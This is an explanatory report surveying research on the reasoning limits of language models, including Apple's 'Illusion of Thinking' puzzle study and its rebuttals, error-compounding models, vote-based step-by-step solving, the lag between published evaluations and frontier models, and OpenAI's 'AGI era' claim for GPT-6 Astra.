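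These results fit the idea that training affects how a model reasons, but they don't show that a model cannot follow a rule. A model that decodes 47% of very unlikely sentences must be doing more than guessing plausible text. O1-preview is also two years old. The retest compared it only with other models, not with people, and some people might also write "thinking" because readers often see the word they expect instead of the one on the page.

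### Other people's false beliefs

Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and truth (*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). In one task, a user states a belief and asks whether they hold it. For example, a user might write that they believe the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, then ask, "Do I believe that?" The correct answer is yes, even though the belief is false.

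GPT-4o answered such questions correctly 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Reasoning therefore doesn't prevent every failure, since R1 did worse on false beliefs than GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model.

Newer models correctly recognized a third person's false belief about 95% of the time, but the user's own false belief only 62.6% of the time. A habit of correcting the user is a more plausible explanation than an inability to represent false beliefs, because recognizing a third person's false belief requires the same understanding. Training could easily produce this habit, since developers want models to correct misinformation. Even so, a model that could not register what a patient wrongly believes would be a poor assistant to a doctor.

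The figures describe models from 2025 and earlier, and such results can quickly become outdated. On related tests, Song and colleagues report in their survey that GPT-3 mostly failed standard tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and want. GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of these tests, but small changes to the questions can still cause them to fail.

### Failures in the models of 2026

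Peer review takes months, so the evidence on models released in 2026 comes mainly from preprints. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026), for example, tested models on rules with nested exceptions, which take the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Such a rule might require every pilot to pass a medical examination, unless the pilot is a veteran, unless the veteran left the service more than ten years ago.

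In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 questions about an invented law on certifying spacecraft. When researchers repeated each of the seven missed questions ten more times, it was wrong in all 70 attempts, so the errors were not random. Every mistake in the March tests was a wrongful rejection of someone or something that met the rules. A more detailed prompt reduced these rejections from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals, and accuracy fell from about 90% to 65%.

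By April, most of the failures had disappeared. The model got only about one question in 68 wrong, although it had the same name and its developer had announced no new version. A change in the weights or default settings could explain this. Either way, a failure that disappears within a month is unlikely to be built into the architecture. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that sells a rule-checking system as an alternative, so they have an interest in showing that LLMs are unpredictable. However, they report the improvement and have published their questions and test software.

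Newer models don't always do better. *A2RBench* (2026) tests abstract reasoning with puzzles that a computer generates and checks. On a set of 108 tasks, GPT-5, from 2025, solved 41, while GPT-5.4 solved 25 and GPT-5.2 solved 19. GPT-5 also used about 3,200 tokens per task, more than three times as many as either of the others. The paper attributes the differences to how much the models reasoned and what strategies they used, not to a simple ranking of ability. Still, the 2026 models were weak at these tasks at the settings the researchers used.

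*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a similar reversal when it asked models to fill in missing parts of logical proofs. On the 50 hardest problems, GPT-5.4 had half the strict accuracy of GPT-5.2, though it did better on a second measure. With so few problems, these estimates are rough. The problems were difficult because everything had to stay consistent over hundreds of steps. Yet the paper also says that the models' written reasoning strongly indicates that they are "not simply pattern-matching", since they worked through which assumptions were in force and which conclusions each rule allowed.

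### Inability or unreliability?

Most of the failures in these studies show that models are unreliable rather than unable to do the task. They succeed on some attempts, wordings or settings but not on others, whereas a model that is unable to do a task fails however anyone asks. For example, GPT-4o solved 63% of the problems that contained an irrelevant clause, so it must have some way of ignoring one.

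An average score can hide large differences in accuracy between questions. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4-mini answered the five letter-counting questions correctly 5, 9, 100, 5 and 44 times out of 100. The average is about 33%, but the model was always right on one question and almost always wrong on three. Researchers therefore need to repeat each question many times. Even then, consistent failure doesn't prove that a model is incapable of the task. GPT-5.4 failed one question 100 times out of 100 until reasoning was switched on, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed 70 times out of 70, but most of the problem had disappeared a month later.

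Tools complicate the distinction further. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on newly generated problems, so that none could have memorised the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the hard problems, which include Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle also used in a disputed Apple study. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by about 17% for GPT-5 and about 44% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. Which scores matter depends on whether one is judging the model alone or the whole system, including its tools.

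Unreliability is a serious defect, but further training or more reasoning can reduce it. A study that finds a model unreliable is therefore much weaker evidence against AGI than one that finds it lacks an ability altogether.

These papers compare models with people less often than their language suggests. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the scores of a school pupil who really understood mathematics would not vary so much when only the names in a problem changed, but they report no test of pupils. According to the survey, people also make some of the errors that LLMs make, such as being swayed by the way a question is framed, so these errors do not show that a model falls short of human ability.

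One of the survey's examples does compare models with people. A 2025 study that Song and colleagues cite found that when information changes several times, older versions interfere with recall of the latest one much more in LLMs than in humans. Critics of LLMs need results like this, which show a large gap between models and people in something that most jobs require. Only a new test can show whether the gap persists in the models of late 2026.

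## Did Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" study show a limit on reasoning?

Apple's study found a weakness in the reasoning models of early 2025: they failed when they had to write out long sequences of exact moves. The study also suggested that such models may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", which goes well beyond what the experiments can support. The dispute is mostly about whether the models failed to find the right method or made errors while carrying it out.

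Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics exams. People did better on the AIME competition in 2025 than in 2024, but models did worse, a possible sign of contamination, which means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. Puzzles also let researchers raise the difficulty in small steps while keeping the rules the same. The study came out in June 2025 and later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading peer-reviewed conference. Several of the researchers also worked on GSM-Symbolic, the school mathematics study with the kiwis.

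### The four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the player moves the N − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, then moves the largest, then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 31 for five, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. Extra disks make the solution longer, but they don't make any single move harder to choose for someone who knows the method.

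| Puzzle | Task | What N counts | Length of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg | Disks | 2^N − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers in a row with one empty space | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Actor-agent pairs | 11 crossings for three pairs |
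| Blocks World | Rearrange stacked blocks into a given order | Blocks | Roughly proportional to N |

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its standard counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and none of the models could use tools. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

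On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest puzzles. Reasoning models write much more per attempt, so the researchers also compared the two kinds at equal numbers of tokens, which gave the standard models more attempts. They found the same pattern across the three levels of difficulty.

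As puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more reasoning before answering. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they unexpectedly began to write less, although most were far below their token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that longer reasoning can help only so far.

Apple's researchers also gave the models a written algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus emphasized such failures and argued that nobody would "solve physics" with systems that couldn't solve the puzzle with eight disks.

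### The objections, and a joke that people took seriously

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the first published rebuttal. Alex Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and originally listed it as first author. After the paper went viral, The Decoder reported that Lawsen said it was a joke full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen calling it "obvious satire". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, cited this admission to criticize people who were still sharing the paper. Researchers have nevertheless cited it as a serious reply. Its arguments may still be correct, but each needs support from another source.

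One objection is that the answers were too long to write down. Lawsen estimates about 10 tokens per move, so 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, more than the 64,000 limit. A model could not have listed every move for 13 disks however well it reasoned. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this problem in BeyondBench by leaving out puzzles whose solutions wouldn't fit. But eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit.

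Lawsen's fallback explanation is that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain some unfinished answers, and perhaps the drop in reasoning tokens. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, considers that drop evidence of good judgment, since a model gains little by working through thousands of error-prone steps. The token counts fit both Chan's explanation and Apple's. But stopping early does not explain an illegal move in the middle of a list.

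The objection about River Crossing is correct. Apple used a three-seat boat for the larger puzzles, but three seats are too few for six or more pairs, so the researchers marked models as failing at impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) gives the general condition that a puzzle with N pairs and k seats has a solution only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1.

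Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens but gives no accuracy figures and says he ran too few trials for a proper test. Chan independently made the same argument and asked why a debate about AGI should consider a model without the code interpreter that ordinary chatbots have. The program shows that a model has the method in some usable form. It is weak evidence that the model worked out the method itself, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and the training data probably contains many copies of the answer.

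A smaller complaint is that Apple's Blocks World prompt, as Lawsen quotes it, specified the minimum number of moves. Finding the minimum is much harder than finding any valid solution, which is all the simulator required. The prompt in Apple's revised paper no longer specifies the minimum.

In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Chan places the study in a long line of papers on the limits of language models and notes that larger models have since overcome many of the problems that earlier papers identified. That is a reason for caution about the word "fundamental", but it doesn't show whether this result is wrong.

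### Apple's replies

Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a revised version. They removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early. With ten disks it came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves, and with eight disks after about 40 of the 255. This is a good answer to the objection about length.

They also limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. The models mostly failed from three pairs on, and three pairs need only 11 crossings, so the main result on this puzzle did not depend on the impossible cases. Claude typically went wrong at about the fourth crossing, though it could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing. That may well be right, but then training data still affects results on the puzzles, which were chosen to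 avoid its influence.

Another criticism was that long answers fail because of random sampling. A language model normally draws each token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. At a setting called temperature zero, it always takes the likeliest token. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 this way and it did worse. Its score fell from 18.2% to zero in Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and from 44.1% to zero in Blocks World with four blocks. Random sampling was therefore not the main cause of the failures. But the likeliest token can also be wrong, and temperature zero doesn't prevent those errors.

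Some critics thought that giving the models an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help because they already knew it. Shojaee and colleagues replied that providing an algorithm didn't help with Checker Jumping either, a less familiar puzzle. However, their algorithm for Checker Jumping is to try possible moves and back up when stuck. That leaves most of the search to the model, so the test didn't isolate the ability to follow instructions.

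They replied that they tested the models without tools because they wanted to measure reasoning, just as a teacher may ask students to integrate by hand when software could do it. This is a fair way to judge the model alone, but not the whole system with its tools.

### A replication with mixed results

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed at around eight disks, which suggests that long answers were not the whole problem. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They began to struggle at four disks, often moving disks legally back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

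The River Crossing results were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini solved cases with up to 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, the largest of which takes about 200 crossings. It also had little trouble with two-seat boats, the kind Apple had used for three pairs. It used the most tokens and failed most often with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat.

The 100-pair puzzle requires little planning. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating the same routine for 197 crossings. With five pairs and three seats, the solution is far shorter, but no such routine works, so the model has to search for it. Gemini could repeat a simple pattern for a long time but failed at a short problem that required planning. The difference was large, though ten trials are too few to measure success rates precisely.

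### How small errors add up

Errors compound over a long list of moves just as they do over a long chain of thought. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, its chance of completing m moves is p^m. For the Tower of Hanoi, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | 1 error in 100 moves | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73.2% | 96.9% | 99.7% |
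| 8 | 255 | 7.7% | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 35.9% | 90.3% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 1.7% | 66.4% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 | 3.8% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will almost never solve a ten-disk puzzle. A model can therefore score zero on a long puzzle even if it is very good at each step.

But this simple formula doesn't fit Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which implies an error rate of roughly 1 in 1,000 moves or lower. At that rate it should have solved eight-disk puzzles about three-quarters of the time, but its accuracy had collapsed by then. The models must have become less accurate per move as the puzzles grew.

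Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. When a model produces each token, its attention mechanism has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter. It does this slightly imprecisely, and in a long text full of similar tokens the imprecision builds up until it tips the model into a wrong answer. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the level of noise and q for the number of ways in which the model can plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, it simplifies to:

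accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

Here c is the length of the task. If errors were independent, a model that completes 100 moves half the time would complete 50 moves 71% of the time and 200 moves 25% of the time. With this formula, the figures are 94% and 16%. Accuracy stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, which looks much more like a collapse.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. For the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the models an explicit rule for which disk to move. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, closely following the predicted curve. Since the models didn't have to find a plan, they conclude that small errors caused the decline, rather than a collapse of reasoning.

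The experiment supports that conclusion better than the curve does. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many declining curves, and this one did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, perhaps because the model switched methods for numbers of different lengths. Apple noticed a similar inconsistency in Claude, which sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, although the early moves are no harder.

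### One move at a time

If errors build up over a long text, a model should do better with a fresh start at every move. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, such a start. Each request contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the new position. They repeated each request until one answer had come back three more times than any other. They threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than about 750 tokens, because these were more likely to be wrong.

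The system solved 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. If the model is right with probability p and wrong answers always agree with each other, the chance that a wrong answer wins by k votes is:

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

If a model gets 1 in 1,000 moves wrong and a move needs a three-vote lead to win, the chance of choosing a wrong move is about one in a billion. The chance of completing all the moves is then about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. Voting works only if a model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. In two runs over the same 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice.

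The million-move result is consistent with Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure at eight disks. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, asked for one move at a time and took votes, while Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did none of these. The result shows that a weak model inside a well-designed system can carry out a known plan for a very long time, but not that the model could have found the plan.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, found that voting also has limits, because more votes don't help when a model keeps making the same mistake. The researchers gave o4-mini, GPT-5.2 and two open models a full strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time. The models almost always got most moves right, but they got a few wrong more than half the time. With 15 checkers of each colour, even GPT-5.2 got some moves wrong that often. The usual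 mistake was to add or drop a checker in a long row of the same colour when writing out the new position.

Pushkin and Abbé overcame this by having the model predict eight moves ahead from several recent positions whenever its answers disagreed. GPT-5.2 then solved every puzzle with 13 to 15 checkers of each colour. The method raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 of each colour from zero to 76%, using about seven million tokens for a solution of 195 moves. Different models had trouble with different moves, so the difficulty does not come from the puzzle itself. Pushkin and Abbé ran GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, and their results don't show how far newer models would get without this method.

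### Following a plan or finding one?

Apple's experiment with the written algorithm suggests that the models' problem in the Tower of Hanoi was execution. If they had failed because they lacked a plan, giving them one should have helped, but it didn't. Their ability to write a correct program also supports this explanation. Pushkin and Abbé complicate it with their finding that o4-mini's errors in this puzzle came mostly from choosing the wrong move, not from recording the new position wrongly. But o4-mini had been given the strategy, so even these errors were failures to apply a known plan.

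The best evidence of a planning failure comes from one 2025 model's attempts at River Crossing with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where there is no routine to follow. Later work on other puzzles is more favourable to language models. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro consistently produced plans for Blocks World that were close to the shortest possible. In its written reasoning, the model worked out which blocks lay on top of the ones it needed and dealt with them in order. The number of reasoning tokens rose in proportion to the complexity of the plan, whereas Apple reported a decline. The model also did well on problems about rewriting graphs, so familiarity with Blocks World probably does not fully explain its performance.

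The transformer design itself doesn't rule out such planning either. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes transformers trained specifically on these puzzles, with a context window that keeps only the information relevant to the next step. They solved over 99% of Blocks World problems and averaged 92% on the Tower of Hanoi with 1 to 15 disks. Most of the remaining errors came from arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers, and disappeared when the researchers handled the arithmetic separately. These models are specialised, so their results don't show how well chatbots plan.

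"The Illusion of Thinking" shows that the models Apple tested could not reliably carry out long, exact procedures in a single answer without tools. The Tower of Hanoi results do not show that the models were unable to find a plan, and the River Crossing results show this only for some tightly constrained puzzles. Neither set of results shows a fundamental barrier, because other systems have solved the same puzzles by splitting up the work. Apple also didn't test people, many of whom would make a mistake somewhere in a handwritten list of 1,023 moves. The weakness still matters for an agent that has to work for days, since most jobs have no simulator to check each step, and a vote among copies of the same model won't catch a mistake that they all make.

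## How far behind current models are the published studies?

The typical published study tests a model that was already behind the best one available at the time of testing, and the developer has usually released a successor by the time the study appears. The size of the gap is less certain. The best-known estimate is about ten months of progress, but in papers that report testing dates the gap is between three and four months.

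### The gap on the day of the test

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) made the broadest attempt to measure the gap. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers published from January 2022 to April 2026, and kept 18,574 that tested named language models on applied work, including medicine, law, education, coding and scientific reasoning. They used a DeepSeek language model to identify which models each paper had tested from its title and abstract, and compared a sample of the results with their own readings.

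Model scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 has 150 points. A paper's gap is the score of the best public model on the day of the test minus the score of the best model in the paper. Among the 12,668 papers whose gap could be calculated, the median was 10.45 points. About 17% of papers had no gap, because they tested the best model then available.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the median gap of 10.45 points by comparing two Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5, which is from a later generation and a more capable product line, scores 149.9. The median gap is about 1.3 times the difference between them. The best public score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the gap equals roughly ten months of progress. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year, more slowly than the best score rose. Researchers do move to newer models, but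 the scores of the models they study rise only about two-thirds as fast as the best public score.

These figures depend heavily on two guesses. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text was available gave a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the others ran their tests 180 days before publication. They also had to decide what "ChatGPT" meant when a paper gave no version, and they chose GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. Other choices give very different results:

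| Papers or assumption | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 10.45 |
| Tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Tests took place a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers that state a test date | 3.52 |
| "ChatGPT" meant the best model it offered at the time | 2.21 |
| Journal articles only | 12.63 |
| Preprints on arXiv only | 2.91 |

The guess about ChatGPT probably makes the gap look too large. In 189 papers that named the model in the full text, it overstated the gap 119 times and never understated it. But assuming that researchers used the best available model understates the gap, because many used an older one. The gap stayed positive and kept growing under every assumption about dates, so the evidence that it exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

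The difference between journals and preprints matters for the debate about reasoning. Apple's puzzle study was fairly current when it came out as a preprint. It is now out of date, which matters mainly because people still cite it.

### Overtaken before submission

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, November 2026) measured the age of models, rather than their capability, in 1,845 publications since 2023 that compared language models with one another or with some other standard. The newest model in each publication was a median of 474 days old, or nearly 16 months, when the work was published. The median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. The 2023 figure is low partly because few chatbots had been available for long by then.

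By 2026, 97% of the publications that studied a model with an identifiable successor came out after that successor's release. A successor here means a newer model in the same developer's line, which may not be better at the task studied.

Most of the delay comes before a journal receives the paper. Among articles with usable dates, the newest model studied was a median of 299 days old at submission, and publication took a further 137 days. Of the 494 articles published after a successor's release, 398 (80.6%) were submitted after it too, so instant peer review would have put only the other 96 in print before the successor came out.

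The time before submission includes choosing a model, getting ethical approval, running the experiment and writing it up. It can also include months at another journal that rejected the paper, so peer review may cause more of the delay than these figures suggest. But "Frontier Lag" measures its gap only up to the day of the test, so slow journals cannot explain that gap if the paper's estimated dates are right.

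A delay of the same length matters more if models go out of use sooner. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through the papers that used them. With each later release year, the period in which a model's use stayed at or above half its peak was 23% shorter. At that rate, the period shrinks by more than half in three years. The analysis leaves out models whose use is still rising, which may make recent models look shorter-lived than they are.

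### The strongest medical evidence tests the oldest models

Outdated evidence matters most in medicine, because doctors and regulators act on it. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 records in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. About half named a model with an identifiable release date. Among these, the average time from the model's release to publication rose from four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026.

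Part of that rise is automatic, because models that get no further updates keep getting older. If researchers had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months. Their move to newer models therefore offset a little over half of the ageing.

Randomised trials, which usually provide the strongest medical evidence, tested models that were a median of 21 months old, while the median for preprints was three months. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Trials of families still under development were no further behind than other studies, so the time that trials take does not seem to explain the gap. The team concludes that the problem is researchers' choice of models, and suggests designing trials so that a newer model can replace the original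 one.

That conclusion is plausible but rests on only 22 trials of current model families. The study also groups "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, so some trials counted as GPT-3.5 may have used a newer model. This is hard to check because half of the trials that named a model gave no identifiable version in the title or abstract.

### Old models, cheap models and weak settings

A study may underestimate what AI can do because the models it covers are out of date. Researchers may also test a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same company is available, or run a strong model at settings that limit its performance.

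*Performance of large language models in prescription review* describes a study conducted in April 2026, but lists its version of ChatGPT as GPT-4o mini, a small, cheaper model from an older generation. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers that had tested a model when a stronger sibling, released within 90 days of it, was already available. The median difference between the siblings was 12.63 points. That figure depends heavily on one release date, because 2,588 of the papers pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, and the data place their releases exactly 90 days apart. Dating GPT-4 one day earlier, as OpenAI does, excludes those pairs and cuts the median to 8.54.

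Elicitation means choosing the prompts, settings and tools that bring out what a model can do. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* used recent models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but left their extra reasoning features off. Such settings can matter more than the choice of model, as GPT-5.4's letter-counting results showed.

A study can have a good reason to use weak settings. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used the default settings of ten chatbots to reproduce what ordinary users get. But such results are poor evidence about what a model cannot do. Readers often can't tell which settings a study used. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of the full texts and 2.2% of the abstracts report whether that mode was on.

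Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how these shortcomings could add up on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They start with Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, such as removing tools and reasoning, which lower the score to 9.9%. Only three of the downgrades were measured directly on the benchmark, and each of those also switches to an older model. The exercise shows that small handicaps can compound, but it doesn't measure how much they lower scores in a typical paper.

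### From experiment to headline

A hypothetical paper shows how the delays and omissions combine. On 1 January 2025, a company releases the best model in the world and a cheaper one that scores 8 points lower. A hospital team with a small budget wants to know whether AI can diagnose patients from written cases. It tests the cheaper model with reasoning and web search off.

The submission and publication dates below use Gabashvili's medians, and the gap is calculated on the assumption that the best public score keeps rising by 12.5 points a year. The test date and the 8-point difference are invented.

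| Date | What happens | Points behind the best public model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | The company releases both models | 8 |
| 1 June 2025 | The team runs its tests | 13 |
| 27 October 2025 | The team submits its paper | 18 |
| 13 March 2026 | The journal publishes it | 23 |

Of the final 23 points, 8 come from the choice of the cheaper model, about 10 from the time before submission and about 5 from the time at the journal. The weak settings are a further handicap that the 23 points don't include, because the Epoch index uses a model's best score on each benchmark.

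The paper's methods section names the model and says that reasoning was turned off. Its abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and that weekend a newspaper reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis. Nobody has lied, but the headline appears to describe models the team never tested.

The abstract's wording in this story is realistic. Gringras and Salahshoor, who give a similar example, estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. The odds of this rose by 23% with each year of publication. They did not track news coverage of any real paper, so they have no figure for how often the last step happens.

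### Outdated does not mean wrong

Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge the main limit of their criticism: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change. The Epoch index measures general ability, and a ten-point lead on it does not guarantee better advice about prescriptions.

Some old findings still hold for newer models. Researchers reported in 2024 that models writing code sometimes invent software packages that don't exist, which lets an attacker publish malicious code under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that the problem persisted. When researchers retested reasoning failures, some had disappeared and others had become worse in a newer model.

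Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that critics test more outdated models than enthusiasts do, a pattern that could make research too pessimistic. The gap was 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions than in papers with positive ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

If an old model could do a task, its successors usually can too, but a failure may disappear with the next release. A failure in one old model is therefore weak evidence about the limits of language models in general. The evidence is much stronger if the failure persists over several generations, in the most capable models and with reasoning and tools available.

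### Cost, access and the value of peer review

Testing the best models is expensive, especially with long reasoning and many repeated attempts. Gringras and Salahshoor worry that only well-funded laboratories with industry ties will be able to do it, and they want research grants to cover access. They did not measure how much of the gap is due to cost. For their own project, they had planned to use GPT-5.4-mini to read the papers but switched to the DeepSeek model, partly because it cost about 7% as much.

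An older or cheaper model can also be the right one to study. A hospital that already uses such a model needs to know how well it works, and a replication may require the original model. Gabashvili warns against treating newness as a measure of quality, since that would discourage both kinds of study.

Giving up peer review would save some time but remove a check on errors. Lawsen's joke reply to Apple spread widely even though it was unreviewed and full of mistakes. Peer review doesn't guarantee sound work, though, as GSM-Symbolic passed it with a statistical test that critics later challenged. Gabashvili suggests releasing the data, code, model versions and test dates before formal approval. Other researchers could then use the results while the models are still current, and reviewers could take the time they need.

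### What a paper should report

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. They would have journals reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items:

- the exact version of the model
- whether the paper is making a claim about the best models, widely used models or a particular product line
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option

This would take about two sentences. Under a different rule in their separate specification for the checklist, a missing model version or test date is grounds for rejection. They have not yet reconciled the two rules. The date seems too important to leave out, since missing dates cause much of the uncertainty in their own estimate of the gap.

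Dates also matter because a model can change while keeping its name. Besides the improvement in Claude Opus 4.6, Simpson and colleagues saw GPT-5.4's score on insurance questions rise from 96.6% to 100% within a month. Scores can also fall. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026), a letter about a review of AI in mental health care, points out that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. *Authors' Reply* (Johnson, Leung and Chan, 2026) agrees that this is a problem. It adds that the treatments combined in health reviews are rarely identical anyway, and that the review recorded versions and test dates where the original studies gave them.

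Medicine has several reporting standards, including CONSORT-AI for clinical trials and TRIPOD-LLM for studies of language models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues think journals mainly need to enforce them. Gringras and Salahshoor reply that none was designed for the most common kind of study, in which researchers give an ordinary chatbot a set of tasks. Even leading journals enforce the easy requirements better than the others. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers, of which 96.9% gave the model version but only 50.9% gave the date of the test.

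A checklist would let readers see how old the models in a study are, but it would not make them newer. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, though they acknowledge that a smaller gap would not prove that better reporting had narrowed it.

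## What was behind OpenAI's claim of an "AGI era" in September 2026?

The claim came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It does not appear in the company's written announcement of GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. Brockman's main reason was that Astra could operate a computer, but his remark spread alongside the model's best score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, 99.9%. Astra's best score in ARC Prize's standard harness was 62.7%.

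### What the company wrote and what its executives said

OpenAI's launch post calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and lists its scores in computer use, coding, science and cybersecurity. The post includes "AGI" only in the names of the ARC benchmarks. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's official account did not use the term either.

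Brockman went further at a press briefing before the launch. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He then said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

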